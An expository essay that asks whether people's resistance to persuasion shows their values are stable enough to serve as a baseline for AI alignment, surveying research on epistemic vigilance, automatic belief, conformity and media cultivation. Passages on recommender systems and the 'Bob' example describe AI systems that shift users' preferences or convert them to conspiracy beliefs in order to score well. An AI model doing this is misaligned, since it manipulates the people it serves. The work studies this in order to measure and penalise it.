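# Resistance to persuasion as evidence that people's values have a stable core

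## The argument in four steps and the terms it uses

Resistance to persuasion is the tendency of people to keep their opinions and goals when someone tries to change them. Political scientists and psychologists study it in elections, advertising and propaganda. It also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. An AI that talks with people every day, chooses what they read and acts for them may change the values it ought to serve. If that happens, agreement between the AI and its users is poor evidence that it serves them well, because the users' values may have shifted toward the AI's.

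Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift" and suggests, as a possible example, that widespread interaction with AI could gradually make people more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own. Some designers have therefore tried to estimate what people would want without the AI's influence, to use as a reference point. If resistance to persuasion shows that people's values are hard to change, the values they already hold might serve as that reference point, even in a society where AI is everywhere.

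### A baseline for a recommender

A recommender system is the software that picks the next video or article on a platform. A viewer might like long documentaries and have little taste for short clips, while the platform has far more clips than documentaries and people who like clips click more often. Software trained to maximize total clicks over many months can do well by showing her clips until she prefers them, and then showing her more. The service is then excellent by her final tastes, but poor by the tastes she would have developed on her own.

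Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive and proposed a way to measure its effects. Engagement, the usual measure, cannot detect the problem, because a system could completely replace a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user kept clicking. They therefore compare the preferences a user develops under the real recommender with those the same user would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts".

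The comparison runs through the items the user actually chose. One values those items twice, first by the preferences she has under the real recommender and then by the preferences she would have had under the random one, and adds up the gap over time:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she chose at time $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences under the real recommender, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is her preferences under the random one. If a clip is worth 9 to the viewer now but would have been worth 3 to her after months of a random feed, it adds 6 to the gap.

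The comparison uses a random feed because it removes the steering. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could see everything on offer and had full control over how her tastes developed, but no such user exists to supply data. A random feed is only a rough substitute, because the viewer still spends her time on a feed. Carroll and colleagues also considered a simpler baseline, the user's initial tastes. But people's tastes change anyway, and a system that avoided every departure from the starting point would prevent those changes.

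They tested the measure on simulated users, in a setting they had designed to make the incentive visible. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time and −1.09 by their natural ones. When the training also rewarded items that users' initial and natural preferences would have favoured, the two scores were 5.28 and 4.57. These numbers illustrate the measure but are not evidence of how far real people's tastes move.

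The same problem arises for any AI that deals with people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues pointed out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that a claim that an AI influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. They use the course the person's preferences would have taken if the AI had done nothing. One of their examples is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them, and want more, if the AI showed him some. The first showing lowers Bob's satisfaction by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it will therefore convert him whenever it plans over more than two steps. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the converted one. The baseline gives a reason to side with the original Bob, because he is the one who would have existed if the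 AI had done nothing. But an AI tied to that baseline gives up on helping people improve on the course their preferences would have taken. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real system.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose capping both how far and how fast an AI may move a person's preferences from a baseline course. They leave the choice of baseline open. In some settings it might be minimal intervention, while for a teaching system it might be what a human tutor would have done.

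This gets harder as AI spreads. A platform can give some of its users a random feed, but nobody can do the equivalent for a society. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Four forces act on each person's values: small random changes, a pull towards the average of the neighbours' values, lessons from the surrounding society, and a pull towards the assistant's model of what the person values, which may be out of date. In such a population, taking away one woman's assistant would not recover the values she would have held without AI, because she would still be influenced by neighbours whose assistants have changed their values.

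### The strong-influence story

Whether people's existing values could stand in for the missing comparison depends on how easily others can change them, and a long tradition holds that this is very easy. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier traces the idea back to ancient Greek opponents of popular rule, who thought that the people would follow the first demagogue to come along. A later version on the left explained the absence of revolt by saying that workers had absorbed the ideology of the dominant classes. Between the world wars, many writers believed that the propaganda of 1914–18 had been able to swing whole populations. Mid-century Americans worried about brainwashing in prison camps and about cinema screens that flashed the name of a soft drink too briefly for anyone to notice. In 2018 Cambridge Analytica became the symbol of this worry.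 The British consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users and offered campaigns advertising fitted to each voter's personality. Kanwal and Tran cite press coverage of it when they write that data-driven advertising can shape voters' attitudes at scale. The newest version concerns AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, ranks persuasive ability from the median person, through the median professional and the best humans, to "genuinely superhuman persuasion". In the most apocalyptic scenarios, as Simon (2026) describes them in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, people stand no chance against such machines.

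### The four steps

If the strong-influence story is right, people's present values are a poor guide to what they would have wanted without AI. If it is wrong, one can build an argument that runs the other way:

1. People screen what others tell them.
2. So messages change people little.
3. So most of people's values do not come from persuaders.
4. So the values people hold when AI is everywhere approximate those they would have held without it.

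Mercier defends the first two steps. In the interview and in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people check a claim against what they already believe and what they know of the speaker, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. He also argues that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers or religious leaders almost never changes public opinion much. He thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, defends something like step 2 for AI. He accepts that chatbots can persuade people but doubts that this will make as much difference as some claim.

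Steps 3 and 4 are further inferences, and accepting the first two steps does not commit Mercier or Simon to them. Step 2 is about how a message affects someone who already has values, while step 3 is about where those values came from, perhaps at an age when screening was weaker. Step 4 also assumes that AI affects values only as a persuader does, by telling people things. Kanwal and Tran would deny this, because on their account preferences on digital platforms spread less by direct persuasion than by what the platform repeatedly shows people, which may include no claim to screen.

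Part of the reasoning behind step 4 appears in work on AI design. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training an AI so that it has no incentive to control certain things, such as a person's political beliefs. The AI may still change these beliefs by accident, so the method is safe only where they are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar et al. suggest that political beliefs may well be stable in this sense, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions.

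That is close to steps 1 and 2, but Farquhar and colleagues infer only that accidental influence may be harmless, not that the beliefs people still hold reveal what they would have believed without the AI. They also compare a state that is both stable and open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which survives random fumbling, or even being used as a mallet, but can easily be taken apart with the right pressure at the right spots. A belief can be stable in this sense and still give way to an AI whose training rewards changing it, and step 4 has to cover that AI too.

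An uninfluenced baseline is the set of values people would hold without one given influence, in this case AI. Parents, schools, churches and newspapers would still have shaped those values, so the result is modest in this respect even if all four steps hold.

### Attitudes, values and the size of an effect

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular object, such as a tax or a candidate. A value is a general goal, such as security or equality, that a person ranks against other goals and applies across many situations. A woman may turn against a tax because she has learned who pays it, yet still rank equality as highly as before. Experiments on persuasion mostly measure attitudes, but steps 3 and 4 are about values, so evidence for step 2 does not automatically support them.

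Computer scientists tend to write about "preferences", a word that covers both and more. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values, which they describe as relatively persistent. The viewer's new taste for clips is in the first layer, so a recommender could change it completely without changing her values.

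Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing someone's mind or conduct by deception or other means that bypass their judgement. Simon distinguishes the two in much the same way. Linch uses "persuasion" for a much wider set of abilities, including deceiving people, capturing their attention, building relationships and shaping preferences. The definition affects the argument because people might be good at resisting persuasion in Simon's sense but bad at resisting it in Linch's. For example, the viewer's tastes changed without the recommender giving her reasons or deceiving her.

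Researchers measure persuasion mainly with two kinds of randomised study. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, show a random half of them a message or engage them in a conversation, and then question everyone. The other half, the control group, sees nothing or something irrelevant. In a field experiment, people encounter the attempt to persuade them in ordinary life and may ignore it. For example, a campaign might post leaflets to randomly chosen streets, and researchers would later compare opinions or votes there with those in the other streets. The field experiment's estimate is closer to what a campaign could achieve because it includes people who threw the leaflet away, whereas a survey experiment nearly guarantees attention.

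Both kinds of study produce an effect size, the difference between the two groups afterwards. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the group that read a message averages 52.5, so the effect is 2.5 points. To compare this with results from other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary in a population. If the SD is 25, the effect is 0.1 SD.

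A percentage point is a different unit, which measures a share of people. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD raises the share of people on the favourable side of neutral from 50% to about 54%, which is 4 percentage points. The same change is also an increase of 8 per cent, which sounds larger. To illustrate what scale points mean for an individual, Simon compares a shift of 10 points out of 100 to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and, after a chat with the barman, leaving lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine. With the same spread of answers, that shift would be 0.4 SD.

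The same average can result from very different patterns. A mean shift of 2.5 points could come from everyone moving by 2.5, or from one person in ten moving by 25 while the rest stayed put. A small effect can also be important, since four percentage points would decide a close election. But a shift of that size is compatible with 96 people in every 100 staying on the side they would have taken anyway, and step 2 relies on those 96.

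## The view that people screen what they are told

Steps 1 and 2 together make up the resilience view. Its account of the screening comes mainly from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Mercier, one of those colleagues, later used the proposal to argue against the tradition that treats the public as easy to lead. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argued that reasonably well-adapted humans should not be strongly gullible, meaning prone to accept harmful messages out of undue deference.

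### Why listeners would need defences

A listener wants to learn something true and useful, while a speaker wants to affect the listener and has a reason to lie if a falsehood would do that better. Sperber and colleagues think deception is a bigger problem for the listener than honest error. Other people are mistaken no more often than he is, and they know things he doesn't, so he might do well enough by trusting blindly in their competence, but trusting blindly in their honesty would be much more dangerous.

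The evolutionary argument starts from this conflict. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier credits it to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, who wrote about animal signals in the 1970s and 1980s. Animals would evolve to stop sending signals if doing so did not benefit them on average, and to stop listening if that did not benefit them, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Communication therefore lasts only where both sides benefit. Humans rely on communication for almost everything they do, so listening must benefit them. Since speakers often have reason to deceive, listeners must have some way of discounting deceivers.

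Some animals solve the problem with signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that has spotted a pack of wild dogs may jump up and down, which shows that it is fit enough to outrun them. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can rely on the signal and save themselves a chase. A human foetus, however, has no honest way to show how much it needs, and it would benefit from more of its mother's resources than she would benefit from giving. The two compete by producing huge quantities of hormones, and the foetus ends up with about what it would have received anyway. Human speech is also easy to fake, because a lie is usually as easy to utter as the truth. On this argument, listeners make up for that by checking what they are told.

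Mercier thinks our ancestors became more open to what they were told over time, rather than starting out gullible and growing more suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. If humanity's ancestors were similar, they started out sceptical, and better checking allowed them to accept more. Sperber and colleagues compare this kind of trust to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions only because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

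The argument shows that people benefit on average from listening to others, which can be true even if they make many mistakes. Someone who learns nine useful truths and accepts one harmful falsehood may still be better off than someone who refuses to listen. Psychological evidence is needed to establish how well people screen what they are told.

### From hearing a claim to believing it

Suppose Nadia takes her car to a garage for a new tyre, and the mechanic tells her the brake pads are worn out too.

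Before Nadia can believe or doubt the mechanic, she has to work out what he means by "worn". She takes him to mean that her brake pads need replacing, because that would matter to her if it were true. All used brake pads are worn to some degree, so the meaning she could most easily agree with is that hers have seen some use, but that would hardly be worth telling her. According to Sperber and colleagues, listeners generally interpret a remark as though they were going to accept it. This trust is tentative, so Nadia can understand the mechanic without yet believing him.

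The remark also leads Nadia to assess the mechanic himself. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning that he knows the truth about the matter, and benevolent, meaning that he intends to share it. The mechanic has taken the wheel off and seen the pads, so he should know, but he will also earn money from the repair. Sperber and colleagues give the similar example of a woman who can be trusted about Japanese prints except when she is selling one. In the interview, Mercier adds that people also consider long-term incentives. If Nadia has used the garage for ten years, the mechanic risks losing a good customer by inventing repairs.

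Weighing all this for every speaker and topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness very quickly, but the experiment did not test whether the people whose faces they trusted were honest.

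Nadia can also check the claim itself. She cannot test it against everything she knows, but understanding it has already brought a few related beliefs to mind: the garage changed the pads last year, and pads usually last longer than that. Sperber and colleagues call testing a claim against such beliefs "coherence checking". It takes little effort because the beliefs have already come to mind, but the one that would have settled the matter may not be among them.

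In this case the claim clashes with what she believes, and the result depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how sure she is of her own belief. If a stranger touting for business had told her the same thing, she could just reject it. If she trusts the mechanic and only vaguely remembers last year's repair, she can correct herself on the spot, as people do when a man they took for 22 tells them he is 29. The decision is harder if she trusts him but also has last year's receipt in the glove box. She must then either trust him less or change her belief about how long brake pads last. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. When it isn't obvious which change is smallest, people have to stop and think.

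The mechanic can see that she doubts him, but he may still be able to convince her. He could remind her that she drives over a mountain pass every day, which she had not connected with her brakes, or show her a brake pad with almost no lining left. Either way, she can see that his conclusion follows from things she accepts, so she no longer has to take his word for it. Sperber and colleagues think the main function of reasoning is to help speakers convince listeners who would not simply trust them, and to help listeners judge whether they ought to be convinced.

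That would explain why people are much better at finding reasons for their own side than against it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. This bias is a defect in a tool for thinking alone, but it is expected in a tool for persuading others. It can even help when people who disagree both want the right answer, because each argues for one side and checks the other's arguments. When everyone in a group already agrees, nobody checks the arguments, and opinions tend to become more extreme.

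The account is about information, and Nadia's example involves a fact she can inspect. The account is harder to apply to a claim that loyalty matters more than fairness. Nadia could test that claim against her other convictions, but it is unclear who counts as competent on the question, or what she could inspect the way she can inspect the worn pad. Step 1 is therefore better supported for the factual beliefs that bear on people's values than for the values themselves.

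### Children before and after the age of four

If vigilance is part of human nature, it should appear early. Sperber and colleagues report that children notice the misuse of a familiar word at 16 months, and that by the age of two they often contradict statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who are kind and have been right before. In experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which the researchers' accomplices all give the same wrong answer, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw.

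Young children's defences against deception are still weak, however. *The Evolution of Testimony* (Michaelian 2013) describes puppet experiments by Mascaro and Sperber. Three-year-olds who had heard that a puppet was a "big liar" tended to believe it anyway, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. Older children were also better at working out that a mean puppet that did not want them to find a sweet would mislead them about where the sweet was.

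At around four, children also begin to pass the standard tests of whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Newer tests that require no speech suggest that children in their second year already expect people to act on false beliefs, so learning what a false belief is may not explain why they become wary of deception at four. Sperber and colleagues therefore offer two other explanations. Children's general ability to control their thoughts and actions may improve at around that age, or they may begin to pay attention to false beliefs because they have become alert to the danger of acquiring them. Children also become more willing and able to mislead other people at this age.

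Michaelian objects that in these experiments the children either knew in advance what the speaker was like or could see for themselves that the speaker was wrong. He is right that the studies show little about how well children spot a liar without such help, which is harder than using a warning. But they do show that young children use information about a speaker when they have it, and that three-year-olds use it less well than four-year-olds. A child who believes a puppet after hearing that it always lies is unlikely to screen her parents closely, and she may learn some of her values from them at that age.

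### Why the vigilance is "open"

Mercier has since renamed epistemic vigilance "open vigilance". In the 80,000 Hours interview he calls this mostly a rebranding, but the new name corrects the natural misreading that vigilant people reject everything they are told. The mechanisms exist so that people can learn from others. The theory therefore predicts that people will change their minds when they hear a good argument or trust a well-informed speaker, and will otherwise largely keep their existing views.

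Mercier cites experiments with small logical and mathematical problems that most people get wrong while feeling sure they are right. When someone explains the correct answer, they change their minds quite easily. He responds to the objection that nobody cares about such puzzles by citing the case of Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others who spent years trying to give mathematics simple logical foundations. As Mercier tells it, they gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that it could not be done. The case shows that people can accept a conclusion even when they have much to lose by it, but it involves a proof, which few disagreements about values have.

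People change their views less when they have only another person's word to go on. If someone guesses the length of the Nile and then learns the guess of an equally well-informed person, it would be sensible to move about halfway toward that guess. On average people move about a third of the way, so they give their own opinion somewhat too much weight. The better-informed person has more influence when the two can talk and she can explain, for example, that she has studied Egypt.

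Evidence against a view rarely makes people hold it more strongly. One well-known experiment seemed to show that American supporters of the Iraq War became more supportive after learning that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Mercier knows of two documented cases of this "backfire effect". In nearly all of the dozens, if not hundreds, of other experiments, people moved towards the evidence, though often not as far as they should have.

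Mercier also disputes the idea that exhaustion makes people easier to persuade. In his view, people who are tired or distracted mostly stop changing their opinions, which is sensible because they are then at their worst at judging arguments. Captors in the Korean War starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake, made them read Mao for hours and killed many of them, but they converted almost nobody. Mercier also says that the original claims about soft-drink messages flashed on cinema screens were invented.

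The same theory explains why Mercier expects mass persuasion to fail. People can come to accept a message that conflicts with their beliefs if they trust its source or are convinced by an argument for it. But an advertisement leaves no time for a proper argument, and its viewers suspect a conflict of interest and know nothing about the advertiser's competence. So they judge the message mainly by whether it fits what they already think. This supports the move from step 1 to step 2, but only for messages of this kind. The theory does not imply that persuasion is weak in general, since a speaker whom people trust, or one who can argue well and answer their objections, should be able to change their minds a good deal.

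People's defences may also be out of date, because they evolved among acquaintances and people now hear claims from strangers about distant events. Mercier accepts this and compares it to diet, where people surrounded by cheap calories do overeat, but by less than one might fear. He gives distrust of vaccines as one example of people being too hard to influence, since those who distrust vaccines have generally heard the accurate claims and rejected them.

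### Beliefs that guide little action

Many people nevertheless say they believe very strange things. Mercier explains this by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple forms of testimony, and people act on them without further thought. When his wife tells him she is at home tonight, he behaves as though he had seen her there. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little connection with their behaviour. For example, he is certain that the Earth is spinning at great speed, but this belief doesn't make him feel sick.

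Conspiracy theories show the difference most clearly. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents has an intuitive belief in a conspiracy. She is frightened, and she keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously. Someone who announces that the CIA organized the attacks of 11 September 2001 says that a ruthless, all-powerful agency murdered thousands of people, yet he shows no fear that it will come for him. According to the interview, people in Pakistan widely believe that the intelligence services commit crimes, but they do not hold conferences about it.

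Mercier's distinction also applies to rumours. In 2016 a false story spread that senior Democrats ran a child sex ring from the basement of a pizzeria in Washington. According to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, millions of believers passed it on, but one man went there with an assault rifle and shot open a door. If the millions had believed the story as they would believe a neighbour's screams, far more would have acted. On Mercier's account, people repeat such stories partly because it benefits them, for instance by making them look well informed or winning approval from others who share the belief.

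Mercier's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a listener might see a bait-and-switch here, since a false belief is false whether or not anyone acts on it. Mercier partly agreed, saying that people are less vigilant about beliefs that matter little to them, and that such beliefs can seriously harm a society when many people hold them.

This concession weakens the four-step argument. Most people's opinions about trade or foreign policy guide very little of their daily conduct, so by Mercier's own account they should guard these opinions less than beliefs about their work or their families. They should guard their values more closely, because values affect much more of what they do. But that holds only for values that actually guide their conduct. A value that someone professes mainly to fit in with her friends could change when her friends do.

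### Whether people believe first and check later

Work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert most directly challenges the order of steps in Nadia's case. In 1990 he and his colleagues told participants that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A sentence such as "A monishna is a star" appeared on a screen, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials participants then had to identify a musical tone, which distracted them from the label. In a later memory test, they tended to remember false sentences from those trials as true. They remembered true sentences as false much less often.

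*On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes a second study, in which participants read crime reports with false statements printed in red. Some had to search for digits while they read. These distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime look worse, even though they had been warned that the red text was untrue. They seemed to act on the false information as if they believed it.

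Gilbert concluded that people automatically believe whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Philosophers call this the Spinozan theory, after Baruch Spinoza. If the theory is right, people who are busy or tired can reject almost nothing they are told.

Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether a monishna was a star, because nothing follows from its not being one. By contrast, learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false suggests a lot about Patrick. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) tested this idea by interrupting participants as they learned that a statement was false. The interruption weakened their memory that it was false only when knowing this was uninformative.

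Their second experiment measured belief more indirectly. Participants read a statement about someone in a photograph, for example that he thinks things turn out for the best, then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was an English word. They were faster when the researchers had labelled the statement true than when it had no label. If understanding a statement meant believing it, they should have been just as fast after the unlabelled statements.

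What people already know also affects whether they accept a statement. Peters describes a version of Gilbert's experiment in which Richter and colleagues used statements that participants had strong beliefs about, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distraction did not make people accept the false ones. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. They found Gilbert's pattern for plausible statements, with participants remembering more false statements as true than true ones as false, and the opposite pattern for implausible statements. This is what one would expect if people check plausibility even when distracted.

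Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, give the strongest recent defence of automatic acceptance. They point out that repeating a claim makes people rate it as more likely to be true, even if the claim is that the Earth is a perfect square. In one study, seeing fake headlines once before roughly doubled the number of times people rated them true. Fact-checks also work better after a false headline than alongside it, which makes sense if rejecting a claim takes attention that reading the headline uses up. They add that critics of Gilbert often rely on experiments that did not distract participants. That is a fair complaint about some of the criticism, but Richter and colleagues did distract theirs. A higher rating also need not mean that someone has accepted the claim, since a person can go from certain to almost certain that the Earth is not a square.

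Memory experiments still find a bias towards truth. In *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), participants more often mistook information labelled false for true than the other way round. But *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) reports evidence against the strong version of Gilbert's theory. Some participants saw a new false claim only through its correction. If they had automatically believed the claim, some of that belief should have remained when they were distracted. Distracted participants later believed it no more than people who had never seen it, and undistracted ones believed it less.

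The strong claim that people believe everything they understand is probably wrong, but people do tend to accept claims that matter little to them and conflict with nothing they know. Repetition makes them more likely to do so. Nadia would probably challenge a false claim about her brakes, but she might accept one about the brakes on Norwegian trains.

Porot and Mandelbaum's theory also allows deeply held values to resist change, but for a different reason than Mercier's. Alongside automatic acceptance, they describe a "psychological immune system" that rejects information threatening beliefs central to a person's self-image, even when the evidence is good. For example, a devoted follower of a public thinker does not become less devoted when experts explain the thinker's mistakes. On Mercier's account, a good enough argument should still persuade people, but on Porot and Mandelbaum's it may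 not, and a value could survive simply because questioning it would hurt.

### How much of the work honest speakers do

Michaelian accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance achieves much. He relies on research into lie detection, in which participants typically watch videos of strangers and judge who is lying. They are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One reason is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that measured this, only five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found the opposite, and the rest found no relationship.

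Constant monitoring may explain little of even the small margin by which people beat chance at detecting lies. Michaelian adopts a suggestion by the psychologist Timothy Levine that a few people lie so transparently that almost anyone can catch them, while the rest are nearly undetectable. If so, listeners would only need to notice when someone behaves very oddly and start paying attention then.

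If listeners are this bad at catching lies, something else must keep communication reliable. Michaelian argues that most people are honest most of the time because lying has drawbacks for the liar. It damages his reputation if others find out, and people brought up to disapprove of lying feel bad about it. It is also hard work, since a liar must suppress the truth and keep an invented story consistent while watching how the listener reacts. Where lies are rare for these reasons, trusting by default is a good policy, and vigilance adds only a little to the reliability of communication.

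Sperber and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They agreed that people are poor at detecting dishonesty from a speaker's behaviour, but thought it more important to ask how people adjust their trust to the topic and the situation. Nadia does not need to read the mechanic's face to know that he profits from the repair. They also held that speakers are honest partly because vigilant listeners leave them fewer situations in which they would gain by lying. Michaelian replies that liars are often deterred by later discovery, through physical evidence or other people, and he does not count this as vigilance. But a damaged reputation deters a liar only if listeners remember who misled them and trust him less afterwards. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what to call vigilance.

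His objection also concerns only how well people judge honesty, and he leaves open how well they judge competence. He accepts that coherence checking filters out some falsehoods, but thinks it takes too much effort to happen often. But the experiments with soft soap and implausible statements suggest that it can be quick and almost effortless, at least when a claim contradicts something people firmly believe.

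Michaelian's case is much stronger where the listener knows little about the subject and the speaker has no obvious motive to deceive. Even vigilant people can be fooled. Szegofi (2026), in *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, tested two methods of disinformation in experiments and found that they worked. In such cases a listener's main protection is that most speakers find lying hard, unpleasant and risky for their reputations. She would lose that protection with a speaker for whom lying was none of these things.

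## The views that influence is slow and social, and that AI escapes the screening

Two views compete with the resilience view, and both are compatible with people being good at checking what others tell them. On the slow-influence view, people absorb most of their values over years through exposure, imitation and shared assumptions, and never encounter them as claims to check. On the AI-exception view, the checking works on human speakers because it depends on cues that AI does not reliably give.

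### Assumptions that travel unstated

The best starting point for the slow-influence view is an example from Sperber and colleagues, who proposed epistemic vigilance. Andy remarks to Barbara that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. The remark is only worth making if a bachelor like Steve would normally have one. Barbara can check whether Steve is single, but Andy never asserts the assumption about bachelors, and she needs it just to see his point. Many cultural assumptions spread this way, as premises behind a vast number of ordinary remarks.

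If Barbara does notice the assumption and objects, she is disagreeing with her whole circle, since Andy has only implied that people around them think this way, so it is easier to go along. Mercier has described giving in to this kind of pressure himself. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* recounts that he once gave twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor and had lost his wallet. Mercier says he did so partly because it is awkward to tell a respectable-looking man to his face that he is a fraud.

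Ideas that people state openly can also get past vigilance if enough people hold them. Agreement among a hundred people is much weaker evidence if they all heard the idea from the same preacher than if each of them worked it out alone. Barbara would probably notice if two friends were repeating the same cousin's story, but she cannot notice this across a whole country. The idea may also have changed as it spread, so that even a reliable original source would not support the version she hears. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance "short-sighted" for this reason, and concede that it does not prevent mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through whole populations.

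An inflated reputation can even prevent the coherence check. If a guru's followers tested his sayings against their other beliefs, they would have to reject the sayings and then doubt him. Instead they leave it to him to explain what the sayings really mean, and because they only half understand the sayings, they find nothing in them that contradicts what they believe.

Institutions make up for some of this. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses in court, and scientific journals send papers to reviewers. But these institutions mostly settle questions of fact, and some other institutions exist to protect a dogma.

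### Copying the majority

Anthropologists have a theory of how common ideas become more common. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1985 that natural selection favours a tendency to copy the majority. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) developed the idea. Suppose 60 per cent of a community thinks a high bride price is proper. If each young person copies one adult at random, 60 per cent of the next generation will think so too. If young people are disproportionately likely to adopt the common view, the share rises to perhaps 65 per cent.

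A simple rule produces almost exactly that rise: look at three adults and side with the majority. If a share $p$ of adults holds the view, the chance that at least two of the three hold it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 0.648 when $p$ is 0.6. If every generation follows the rule, the share goes from 60 per cent to 65, 72, 80, 90 and then 97, although nobody has offered anyone a reason to prefer high bride prices.

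Henrich and Boyd explain the tendency by arguing that people also learn a little for themselves, so their choices are somewhat better than chance and the common choice is more likely to be right than a random one. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that after a sudden change in the environment the majority would be out of date. Henrich and Boyd simulated environments that changed over time as well as from place to place, and conformity still evolved under a very broad range of conditions. Their simulations show that such a bias could have evolved, but not that people have it.

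The theory does explain why the Amish of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, have kept their own values despite constant contact with neighbours who live differently. Random copying cannot explain this, because the difference between the two groups would shrink every generation if even 5 per cent of each took their beliefs from the other.

Plenty of evidence shows that majorities influence people. *How wise is the crowd* cites experiments going back to the 1950s in which larger majorities had more influence. This pattern alone does not establish a conformist bias, because someone who copied people at random would also follow large majorities more often than small ones.

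Defenders of the resilience view reply that following a majority can be good judgement. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, cite mathematical models that show how powerful the strategy is, and conclude that people are good at taking majority opinion into account when it is presented in a natural form. For example, if three advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time.

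This defends copying well on questions of fact, but much less well on values, where advisers have no record of being right. People may also miscount how many others hold a belief. Morgan, Acerbi and Van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, distinguish counting the people who hold a belief from counting the times it appears. Someone who counts appearances could mistake one man who repeats himself ten times for ten men who agree.

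### Stories and headlines

The communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues applied a similar idea to television in cultivation theory, which they developed from the late 1960s. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whether a particular message or type of programme changed its audience, while Gerbner's group studied what nearly all programmes had in common. In American prime-time drama, according to museum.tv's *Audience Research*, men outnumbered women three to one and crime was at least ten times as common as in real life. Women, minorities, the young and the old were more likely to be victims. Viewers can pick up the idea that the world is dangerous, or that some people count for more than others, from who appears, who wins and who gets hurt, even if no character says so.

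In *Violence profile no. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) regard storytelling as essential to how people learn a society's roles and values. They say that parents, teachers and clergy used to tell most of the stories, but that television had come to tell almost everybody the same ones. Their theory therefore predicts "mainstreaming", in which heavy viewing draws different groups towards a shared outlook. In their surveys, non-white Americans were more mistrustful of other people than white Americans were overall, but heavier viewing was associated with less mistrust among non-white Americans and more among white Americans. The theory also predicts "resonance", a stronger effect where television matches a viewer's own surroundings, as it does for people in high-crime areas.

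Cultivation researchers do not mention television in their survey questions, because they think it makes no difference whether people know where their beliefs came from. If they are right, people's defences have a serious gap. Nadia can discount what the mechanic says about her brakes because she remembers who said it and what he stood to earn, but a viewer who has forgotten that her picture of crime came from police dramas can't discount it because of its source.

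News coverage may also affect what people think about. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. The voters' priorities largely matched those of the news media. McCombs and Shaw called this the agenda-setting function of the media. Researchers later extended the idea to which features of an issue or candidate seem important (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004).

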